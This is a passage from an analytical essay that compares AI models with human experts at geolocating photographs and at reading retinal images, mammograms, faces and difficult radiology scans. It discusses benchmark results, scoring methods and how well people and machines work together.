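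The result may not reflect general ability. One of Alexander's readers, Daniel Kang, argued that OpenAI had very likely trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style problems, since developers look for tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. If so, o3 would be partly purpose-built for geolocation. Alexander found this plausible but pointed to another benchmark, DeepGuessr, where the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as models that reason at length, though he expected the older ones to have had much less training of that kind. If he is right, most of the skill came from the huge body of text and captioned pictures that all such models learn from.

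### Three experts and nine models

Talreja and colleagues compared models with the strongest human players by asking three experts and nine models to name the country in scenes from GeoGuessr maps. The table gives results for the experts and the five best-known proprietary models.

| Player or model | Right country |
|---|---|
| Radu Casapu, world champion | 97.3% |
| Joshua Diao, Champion Division | 96.7% |
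| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% |
| Tejas Santanam, Champion Division | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% |

The experts' percentages match whole numbers of the 150 scenes that all three explained, and the models' match whole numbers of the full 500, which suggests that the two groups were scored on different sets. If so, Casapu named the wrong country in four of 150 scenes and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 44 of 500. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could arise if the shared scenes were easier. But the best model did slightly better than Santanam, so the models of 2025 were already within the range of the very best players, though not at the top of it.

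The experts sometimes had the game's compass, and the models all received the same prompt, which may not have suited them all. Naming the country is also a coarse test that shows who avoids big mistakes but not who gets closest. A guess in the wrong corner of Brazil counts as correct, while one just across the border between Austria and Slovenia counts as wrong.

The newest of these models, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025. In July 2026, Casapu told Georgia Tech he thought that perhaps only a handful of players could still outperform some of the top models, and that soon nobody might. He expected consistency to make a machine harder to beat than another person, because even top players make mistakes. Casapu has a good sense of what champions can do, but this was only his impression, and the published scores do not measure how often the newest models blunder against players of his class.

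### 6,000 photographs from Flickr

In September 2026 Anthropic reported much stronger results. It asked its own models and several open-weights models, which anyone can download, to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken. The models had no hidden location data and couldn't use search or other tools. Anthropic had balanced the photographs across continents and removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups.

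| Model | Median error (km) | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 | 16.7% |

The median makes the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview look larger than it is. Opus 5's median error was almost five times as large, but it placed about three quarters as many photographs within 1 km. The median can also hide a difference, as with Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5, which had practically the same median although Kimi K3 placed far more photographs almost exactly. The median depends only on the middle guess when guesses are ranked by error. If that guess falls between the photographs a model places well and those it places badly, a few more successes can shift the median by a hundred kilometres.

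Anthropic attributes the jump to better vision and more knowledge of the world. One photograph showed a Cape Town pub called the Stag's Head. The name strongly suggested a more famous pub in New Zealand, so the other clues had to outweigh it. Mythos 5 combined the name with those clues and chose Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on the New Zealand pub. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, while Opus 5 wavered and finally chose Melbourne.

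Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos", but no human tried to locate these photos. The human figures are median errors from PIGEON's 2023 matches, 151 km for Champions and 174 km for Masters. On that comparison, both Mythos models are well ahead of the Champions, and Opus 5 is roughly level with the Masters.

The players could turn around and walk along the street, while the models had a single still picture, which should have made the models' task harder. But the models' pictures came from Flickr, and people tend to photograph places worth visiting, while Street View cars mostly record ordinary roads. That should have made the models' task easier. Mythos Preview placed nearly a quarter of the Flickr photographs within 1 km, while PIGEON did so for only about 5% of its Street View scenes, even with four views of each.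 Part of this difference must be skill, but it also suggests that many of the Flickr photographs show places that a well-informed judge can identify outright.

The choice of photographs alone can change a score by more than the gap between Champions and Masters. PIGEOTTO, the version of PIGEON for ordinary photographs, had a median error of 147 km on one Flickr collection and 333 km on another. We cannot tell how hard Anthropic's photographs were without people's guesses on them. The Mythos models' lead is too large to dismiss, but the human score used for comparison comes from a different contest.

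The photographs come from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training. This is a lesser worry because Anthropic repeated the test with photographs from after the models' knowledge cutoff and found a similar distribution of results.

### Photographs that nobody had published

Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using openly available evidence, has tested models on its own work since 2025. In April of that year its founder, Eliot Higgins, said the models had improved dramatically since 2023. He compared them to an electric whisk, which works faster but leaves the cook to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025). GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Two months later Google's AI Mode had taken the lead. It was the only model to recognise a beach at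 Noordwijk in the Netherlands, which two versions of the new GPT-5 placed in France. GIJN also reports that GPT-5 did worse on this test than older OpenAI models, so newer models are not always better at geolocation.

Bellingcat's *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, October 2026) addresses Anthropic's claim directly with a harder test. Each model had to give a single pair of coordinates for each of 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet. The test covered commercial models from five large developers, the open-weights Kimi models, and two systems made for geolocation, GeoSeer and GeoCLIP. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best.

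Postma and Ramalho scored every answer in two ways. The GeoGuessr score shows whether a model finds the right general area, but it barely separates small errors. An error of 500 metres earns about 4,998 points and one of 5 km about 4,983. That difference in distance matters a lot to an investigator who needs to know which building is in the picture, so they added a mean log score. It runs from 0 to 100 and rewards every tenfold reduction in error equally, so going from 5 km to 500 metres gains as much as going from 500 km to 50 km.

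Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km of their true locations, and the best model placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho concluded that some models are extremely good at finding the general area, but that none comes close to finding the exact spot every time, so people are still needed. They added that in military use a wrong location can get people killed.

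Despite this verdict, Bellingcat's numbers agree rather well with Anthropic's. Ten photographs out of 52 is 19%, close to the 18% to 24% that Anthropic's three best models placed within 1 km. A model that places more than half of the photographs within 25 km has a median error below 25 km, which is better than any result in Anthropic's table and far below the Champions' 151 km. Bellingcat obtained this result on photographs that no model could have seen before. The two organisations disagree mainly about the standard. Anthropic compared its models with players who guess in a minute or so, while Bellingcat judged models by the accuracy that a published investigation requires. Neither test compared models with a professional investigator who can spend hours checking a picture against satellite images.

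A smaller test from China points the same way. The fact-checking team at the news outlet The Paper took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and removed the coordinates (*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* [Has AI surpassed people at geolocation?], NetEase, 2026). The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. It placed six photographs within 1 km and a seventh within 25 km. Free versions of Gemini and DeepSeek had median errors of 259 km and 420 km.

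ChatGPT could search the web, which makes this a different task from Anthropic's. To locate a photograph of the Chilean coast, it identified a pier and then found a government decree mentioning a pier and a promenade in the bay of Porvenir. Human investigators also work this way, but GeoGuessr players do not. The team ran the test only once and warns that ten photographs are too few for a firm conclusion.

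### Rounds from the world championship

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) uses the most demanding scenes. It took 42 rounds, along with the finalists' guesses, from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships. It rebuilt the surroundings of each starting point from stored Street View pictures, so that a model could turn the camera, zoom and walk along the street as a player can. The models had no web access in the main test. Claude Opus 4.8 came first of the 23 models with an average of 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km.

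The finalists had one minute per round but could click on a map. The models had up to 40 steps and could move the camera several times in each, but they had to give coordinates from memory. It is hard to say which side these differences helped more.

Taking the better of two guesses favours the people. A finalist who picks the wrong country doesn't lower the human average if the other gets it right, whereas every mistake by a model counts. If the two players' errors were independent and followed a simple exponential curve, a single finalist would average about 4,560 points instead of 4,770. The gap would be smaller if the finalists tended to misjudge the same scenes, and larger if they rarely missed but then missed by a continent. Mao and colleagues call the human reference optimistic.

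Many of the models' low scores also come from failing to answer. Across all 23 models, 46% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model used up its 40 steps or said that it did not know. Any guess would have earned some points. The table shows how much these missing answers affect the scores.

| Model | Average, all 42 rounds | Median, all 42 rounds | Rounds scoring zero | Average of the others |
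|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,923 | 2 | 4,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,306 | 4,949 | 4 | 4,760 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,763 | 7 | 4,578 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 4,872 | 18 | 4,937 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 0 | 37 | 4,987 |

The last column overstates the skill of models that answer only when they are sure. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered five rounds, so its near-perfect average is little evidence of how it would have done in the other 37. Claude Fable 5's result is stronger evidence of skill. Its median of 4,872 includes its 18 zeros, so it came within roughly 40 km of the true location in about half of all the rounds. It ran out of steps in 15 of the rounds it missed. It might well have matched the finalists if it had managed its steps better, although nobody can know what it would have guessed.

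Taking away the ability to move along the street helped nine of the 13 models in this part of the study, and Opus 4.8 averaged 4,646 points on the championship rounds without it. Most of the models had been wasting steps. Opus 4.8 typically looked at less than a third of the sphere around the camera and never tilted it up or down. Its score of 4,646 is higher than my rough estimate for a single finalist, which assumes that finalists' errors are independent, but 124 points below the better of two finalists.

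Mao and colleagues also removed the top or bottom half of every view. Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its full-view score and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%, averaged over both versions and two sets of locations. The strongest models seem to have more cues than they need, so that they can rely on the road and its markings when the sky and rooftops are hidden. GPT-5.5 was an exception. It was among the three best models with full views but kept only 52% of its score. Some of these losses again came from running out of steps, because every model tried to tilt the camera towards the missing half.

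The finals were broadcast, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. To check this, Mao and colleagues also tested the models on 80 locations they chose themselves. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, and 19 of the 23 scored higher on the new locations, so memory of the broadcasts probably did not help them.

The 23 models did not include Mythos 5, Opus 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the finalists beat models that were no longer the best available by the time the study appeared.

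### Why the results disagree

None of these studies tested the newest models against human players. Top players were compared with older models. Casapu's scores are reported alongside those of models from 2025, and the championship finalists beat Opus 4.8. Mythos, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have been compared only with a set of numbers from 2023 or assessed against an investigator's standard of proof. Some studies can therefore suggest that people still lead, and others that the latest models are superhuman, without contradicting one another.

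The choice between median and average scores also matters, because a few very bad guesses lower the average but barely change the median. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT had by far the lowest median error of the commercial chatbots, but GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao earned more points in total because they were more consistent across different kinds of pictures. Opus 4.8's results in the championship rounds show a similar gap. Its median score corresponds to an error of about 23 km, but two unanswered rounds and some bad guesses lowered its average score to the equivalent of a 207 km error. Casapu expects machines to win through consistency, but in these rounds large misses held the best model back.

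Street View suits expert players because some of their cues come from how Google took the pictures. Talreja and colleagues found that the experts' explanations sometimes cited the Street View car, the quality of its camera or the areas that Google has covered. These cues don't help with a holiday photograph. Models have learned from all kinds of pictures, so their advantage may be largest on the kinds that players have practised least. This is a guess, because no study has compared players of Casapu's class with the latest models on ordinary photographs.

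Finally, small choices in the setup can change a model's score by more than the gap between a model and a champion. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2,851 points as an agent in the championship rounds, where it ran out of steps 17 times. On *GeoGuessBench*, a small online benchmark, the same model averaged 4,757 on 100 street-level photographs, close to the finalists' 4,770, though the places were different. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, web search nearly doubled one model's score, but another model spent its steps searching and scored zero on all 42 rounds. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues also found, in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, that results on unpublished photographs varied substantially with the model and the prompt. A high score on fresh photographs is hard to get by accident, so it is better evidence of a model's ability than a low score, which may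 only reflect a poor setup.

For that reason I give more weight to the good results than to the bad ones. Based on them, the best models of late 2026 can probably locate a typical photograph at least as accurately as a champion could in the same time. The results do not yet show that the models reliably beat the best players, because that would require testing both on many of the same photographs.

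| Study | Photographs | Human comparison | Equal conditions? | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson's match, April 2025 | 5 Street View scenes | One Master player | No, o3 took longer and could search | o3, narrowly |
| GeoBench, as of spring 2025 | Five GeoGuessr community maps | Professional players | Unclear | About even |
| Talreja and colleagues | 500 GeoGuessr scenes | World champion and two other top players | Nearly, but people sometimes had a compass | World champion |
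| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photographs | Players' results in Street View duels | No, different task | Mythos models |
| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished photographs | Accuracy needed for an investigation | Not a contest | No model met the standard |
| The Paper, on NetEase | 10 private photographs | Players' results in Street View duels | No, different task and web search | ChatGPT, on median error |
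| Mao and colleagues | 42 championship rounds | Better of two finalists in each round | No, different time limits and tools | Finalists |

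## How long did machines take to match specialists at reading medical images and faces?

Geolocation studies that compare machines with top players use a few hundred pictures at most. Medical studies are far larger, some covering more than 100,000 patients. Purpose-built systems matched ordinary specialists at spotting diabetic eye disease in 2016, at comparing faces in 2017 and at reading mammograms from about 2020. General-purpose models did not catch up with trainee radiologists on difficult scans until November 2025.

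Two numbers describe how well someone reads screening pictures: the share of sick people they catch and the share of healthy people they clear. Doctors call the first number sensitivity, which is confusing because psychologists use the same word for d′. A cautious reader can catch more disease simply by calling more people back, but will then clear fewer of the healthy. To separate skill from caution, convert each share into a distance along the bell curve and add the two:

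d′ = z(share caught) + z(share cleared)

A reader who catches 84% of the sick and clears 84% of the healthy has a d′ of about 2, since z(84%) is about 1. A reader who catches 93% but clears only 70% has the same d′, so this reader is equally skilled but readier to call someone sick.

### Diabetic eye disease

High blood sugar can damage the retina, causing diabetic retinopathy, the most common cause of blindness among working-age adults. Doctors look for the disease in photographs of the retina. Johnson (2018) collected published results in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, written for AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress. The last column of the table is calculated from these results using the formula above.

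| Judge | Year | Cases caught | Healthy eyes cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 2.2 |
| Later algorithm | 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% | 1.8 |
| Later algorithm | 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% | 2.1 |
| Later algorithm | 2016 | 93.8% | 72.2% | 2.1 |
| Google's algorithm | 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 3.5 |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | – | 82% | 95% | 2.6 |

None of the systems before Google's clearly improved on the first one. The systems in the table were tested on different photographs and with different definitions of disease, so small differences between them mean little. But Gulshan and colleagues at Google also tested their system on the public photographs used for the 2013 result and the other 2016 result. It caught 96.1% of cases and cleared 93.9% of healthy eyes, so easier photographs don't explain the improvement. The system was a neural network trained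 on about 128,000 photographs graded by ophthalmologists. PlaNet applied the same method to geolocation in the same year.

Johnson concludes that machines took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates in the record, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The record also doesn't show when machines passed untrained people, because the first algorithm was already close to the specialists.

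Rating the machines "slightly above" specialists is also generous, because these studies use the pooled opinion of several experts as the correct answer. A machine can agree with the panel more often than a single doctor does, but such a test cannot show that it reads the picture better than the panel. Google's algorithm performed about as well as the eight ophthalmologists who took the same test.

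In a 2019 study, ten ophthalmologists of varying training graded 1,796 eye pictures, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports that general ophthalmologists working alone were significantly less accurate than the study's algorithm, and that retina specialists were not significantly more accurate than it. With only ten doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the retina specialists.

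### Breast cancer

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. In most other countries, two radiologists read it and a panel settles disagreements. An AI system can therefore match a single radiologist but still perform worse than two radiologists backed by a panel.

Google claimed to have passed radiologists in January 2020, when McKinney and colleagues published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. Their system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points in the United States and 1.2 in the United Kingdom, and reduced missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points. In a separate test, it beat all six radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a random cancer case above a random healthy one, was 11.5 points higher than their average.

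By contrast, another 2020 study, *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, found that no single algorithm did better than ordinary American radiologists had done on more than 144,000 American mammograms. The two studies tested different algorithms, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that in 2020 the best system was about level with ordinary radiologists or somewhat ahead, and others were still behind.

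Later studies ran AI systems on records from European screening programmes. The table compares AI alone with the first of the two radiologists. The Danish figures come from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the Norwegian ones from *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, and the British ones from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's system.

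| Programme | Judge | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | First radiologist | 63.5% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Denmark | AI alone | 62.6% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Norway | First radiologist | 68.6% | 97.6% | 2.5 |
| Norway | AI alone | 68.3% | 97.6% | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | First reader | 43.7% | 95.2% | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | AI alone | 54.1% | 94.3% | 1.7 |

The British percentages are low because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the next screening, three years later, as missed. Many of those may not have been visible on the first image. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers the programme found at the time, the AI system caught 91%.

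In Denmark, the radiologists and the AI system found nearly the same number of cancers, but the types differed. The radiologists caught 1,252 of the cancers that screening had detected, and the AI system caught 1,156. Of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, the radiologists had caught 39 and the AI system 117. This difference is partly due to how the study groups cancers. The first group favours the radiologists because it contains cancers they acted on, and the second favours the AI system because it contains cancers that screening missed.

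It is harder to say whether AI alone has passed the full team of two readers and a panel. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the team in Denmark caught 73.9% of cancers, about ten percentage points more than one radiologist. An AI system that only matched a single reader would therefore fall well short of the team. In the British study, the AI system caught 54% of invasive cancers and the team caught 46%. But the AI system would have called back 6.5% of all women, compared with the programme's 4.0%, so some of its advantage came from calling back more women.

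The British system also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but only 58% of those flags marked the precise spot where the tumour later appeared. The system therefore clearly detected the tumour early in about 15% of interval cancers. In the other flagged cases, it may have reacted to something else in the image.

### What the Swedish trial compared

The strongest evidence about AI in mammography is a randomised trial that compared radiologists with and without AI support. It did not test AI alone. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. In the other, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious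 areas.

In a trial that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical AI (Sánchez, 2026). Greater accuracy with less human work is impressive, and differences between the women are unlikely to explain it because they were assigned at random.

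The benefit to patients of this extra detection is less clear. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. If the additional 1.4 would all have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by a similar amount. They fell by 0.21, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

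### Faces

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people across the whole range of human skill at comparing faces, from untrained students to forensic examiners, who compare faces for police and courts. The participants also included super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces, and fingerprint examiners, who are used to forensic comparison but not to faces. Each person saw 20 difficult pairs of photographs and rated how confident they were that each pair showed the same person. The study also tested four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs.

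| People | Median AUC | Algorithm | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 | 2015 | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 2017, first | 0.85 |
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 2017, second | 0.96 |

Face recognition algorithms went from the accuracy of students to that of the typical forensic examiner in about two years. The examiners had three months and their usual tools, so time pressure didn't hold them back. The test used only 20 pairs of faces, so the difference between the examiners' median score of 0.93 and the algorithm's 0.96 means little. Many examiners may also have been better than the algorithm, even though it scored above their median.

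It is also unclear which people are best at comparing faces, so an algorithm that beats typical examiners on one test may not have beaten the best people. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), super-recognisers got 97% right on another hard test of face pairs, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. There were only seven super-recognisers, and their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. But they did at least as well as the examiners in this study, whereas Phillips and colleagues had found super-recognisers well behind.

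### When it helps to pair a person with a machine

Phillips and colleagues also averaged each examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The median AUC of these pairs was 1.0, a perfect score, and higher than that of two examiners together. This is about what we would expect if the examiner and the algorithm made independent errors. The median examiner's AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of 2.1, and the algorithm's 0.96 to 2.5. With independent errors, the best combination would have a d′ of 3.2 and an AUC of 0.99, which is practically indistinguishable from 1.0 on a test of 20 image pairs.

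By the same arithmetic, pairing helps little, and can hurt, when one judge is much better than the other. Suppose a machine has a d′ of 3 and a doctor a d′ of 1, again with independent errors. With ideal weights they reach 3.16 together, barely better than the machine alone. If they simply average their ratings, they reach 2.83, which is worse. A plain average beats the better judge only when the weaker judge's d′ is at least 41% of the better one's, and the threshold is higher if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Pairing therefore helps most when machines are about as good as people. If the machines keep improving, a person who gives their own opinion too much weight will eventually make the result worse.

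The eye study fits this pattern. Health Data Management reports that with the algorithm's help, general ophthalmologists only matched its performance, while retina specialists began to exceed it. The general ophthalmologists apparently had little to add. In mammography, where people and machines find different cancers, Kelly and colleagues used the old records to simulate replacing the second human reader with AI. The human and AI together found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but failed to find 40 that the two people had caught. Total reading time fell by 32%, although the panel had 60% more disagreements and other flagged cases to settle. This was a simulation, and a real panel might not have accepted the AI's reading every time it was right.

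Doctors are often bad at combining their opinion with a machine's. A review by Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors can also trust a machine too much. In smaller studies in the same review, their accuracy dropped sharply when the AI system's advice was wrong.

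To pair well with a machine, people need to show how sure they are. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used all seven points of a scale running from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. Averaging a person's rating with a machine's makes better use of the examiners' ratings, because the machine's confident "different" outweighs the person's doubtful "same".

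### From the test to the clinic

In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran their system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged far too many women for recall. At one of the two screening services it flagged 11.3%, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other 12.3%, against 5.3%. The researchers had used mammograms from 2016 to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a mammogram. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the human readers' 4.7% at both services.

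The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 both in the old records and in live use, when scored in the same way. But the scores it gave had changed, so a threshold that suited the old images no longer suited the new ones, a problem that a benchmark reporting only AUC would not reveal. There was a hint of this change in the earlier records, where the system called back 10.9% of women scanned with a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned with an older one.

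A retinal screening system in Thailand matched retina specialists during community screening, but it rejected between 8% and 39% of the photographs as too poor to read, according to Retinal Physician. Poor lighting and slow connections also caused problems. The first system cleared in the United States, in 2018, had to be tested on 900 patients in primary care. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly ruled out disease in 90.7% of healthy patients, which gives a d′ of 2.5. Google's algorithm scored much higher on its test set, at 3.5, but 2.5 is close to the average ophthalmologist in Johnson's record. The systems and the standards of diagnosis differed, so moving into the clinic probably explains only part of the gap.

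Human error can limit the whole process when people make the final decision on matches found by a machine. Passport offices use face recognition software to find possible matches for a new applicant, and an officer then decides whether any of them is the same person. The software makes the officer's task harder because it selects people who look alike. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a test modelled on this task, in which students were right 46% of the time, forensic examiners 69% and super-recognisers 76%.

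Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If relying on AI did cause it, the human standard against which researchers measure machines is lower as a result.

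### General-purpose models on hard scans

Radiologists have to name any disease in any part of the body, whereas a mammography system answers one question about one kind of image. Only general-purpose models attempt anything similar to the radiologist's task. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each reader gave a single diagnosis, which earned one point if exact and half a point if partly correct. In November 2025 the team ran the same cases on a newer model and published the result as *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

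| Judge | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Four trainee radiologists | 2025 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, average of three longer-thinking runs | November 2025 | 57% |
| Four qualified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |

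The best score nearly doubled in about three months. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had switched between several bowel diseases before giving the wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described the signs of inflammation and ruled out the alternatives.

The claim that Gemini 3 Pro had outscored the trainees is less certain. The paper gives the trainees' overall score as 45%, but it also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Those three scores average 56%, which would put the model level with the trainees. The selection of cases also favoured the radiologists. Two radiologists chose the cases and kept only diagnoses that both had seen in the previous five years and that could be made from the image alone.

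The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating with each answer. A confident correct answer earns full points, an equally confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, The Decoder reports, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists. The models' remaining weakness was giving many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and several would have scored much better if they had expressed doubt more often.

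Gemini 3 Pro again came closest to the radiologists on accuracy. In November 2025 it had been at least 26 percentage points behind, and now it was nearly level. Because the model was the same, most of that change must come from the new cases, the new panel or the option not to answer, rather than from half a year of progress in AI. Surprisingly, no newer model was more accurate, although some may have lost accuracy by saying "I don't know" more often. The test was too early to include GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

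### Purpose-built systems came first

The table gives the earliest date at which good evidence puts machines at each human level.

| Task and kind of system | Untrained people | Ordinary specialists | Best specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, purpose-built | No comparison | 2016 | About level in 2019 |
| Faces, purpose-built | 2015 | 2017 | Unclear |
| Mammograms, purpose-built | No comparison | About 2020 | Unclear |
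| Hard scans, general-purpose | No comparison, but level with trainees in late 2025 | Nearly level in 2026, on accuracy alone | Not yet |

Purpose-built systems matched ordinary specialists six to ten years before general-purpose models came close. But this gap exaggerates the delay, because the two kinds of system did different jobs. Google's 2016 algorithm could not have diagnosed appendicitis, so part of the gap reflects the difficulty of reading the whole body. Some developers are now building systems that fall between the two kinds. In September 2026, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) announced a Chinese system as the first expert-level AI for medical imaging in general. The delay is measured more fairly when both kinds of system do the same task. Photo geolocation comes closest to this, and general-purpose models reached the level of strong ranked players there in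 2025, two years after PIGEON.

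## Which cues do the machines use, and can people see them?

A machine can beat an expert in three ways. It can weight the same cues better, as Goldberg's formulas did when they beat the psychologists they were modeled on. It can use more cues of the same kind, such as the bollards of every country when the expert knows the bollards of most countries. Or it can use cues that people cannot perceive.

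The difference matters for forecasting because a machine can exceed the limit set by what people can see only if it uses cues they can't see. Suppose a picture holds 36 independent cues to which of two answers is correct, each with a d′ of 0.5. People can see 16 of the cues, and an expert knows nine of those 16 but weights them inconsistently. These figures are invented, but they show how much each kind of advantage could help.

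| Judge | Cues used | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with inconsistent weights | 9 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Same cues, ideal weights | 9 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Every cue that people can see | 16 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Every cue in the picture | 36 | 3.0 | 93% |

Better weights and wider knowledge would bring a machine to 84%, which a perfect human expert could also reach. The last nine points come from cues that no person could use. A machine that has just passed the expert may therefore have 11 points left to gain, or 20 if it can detect those cues.

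### Asking the models for their reasons

The simplest way to find out which cues a model uses is to ask it. Talreja and colleagues asked nine models to explain their guesses and compared the answers with the 800 explanations their three GeoGuessr experts had written for 500 scenes. The experts were told to describe features that a non-expert could check, say where they occur and admit when a clue was weak.

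A language model did the scoring. It took each statement in a model's explanation, compared it with the expert's whole explanation and gave up to 100 points for how well the two agreed. The average is the precision. It then did the same in the other direction, checking how much of what the expert wrote also appeared in the model's explanation, which gives the recall. The final score, F1, combines them and is low if either is low:

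F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under the grading rules, two explanations match on a cue if they cite the same visual feature, even if they draw different conclusions from it. For example, they match on white outer road lines even if one calls the lines typical of Africa and the other calls them typical of the Middle East. In a scene from the Philippines, a model and an expert both cited a basketball hoop and coconut palms. The expert also mentioned the flat ground and signs of the wet season, which the model did not, and the model added the "general atmosphere" of a provincial road. A human grader gave the model's explanation an F1 score of 38.

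| Explanation compared with an expert's | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the same explanation | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| Another expert | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, a small open-weights model | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Language model told the place but not shown the picture | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
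| Expert's explanation of a different scene | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

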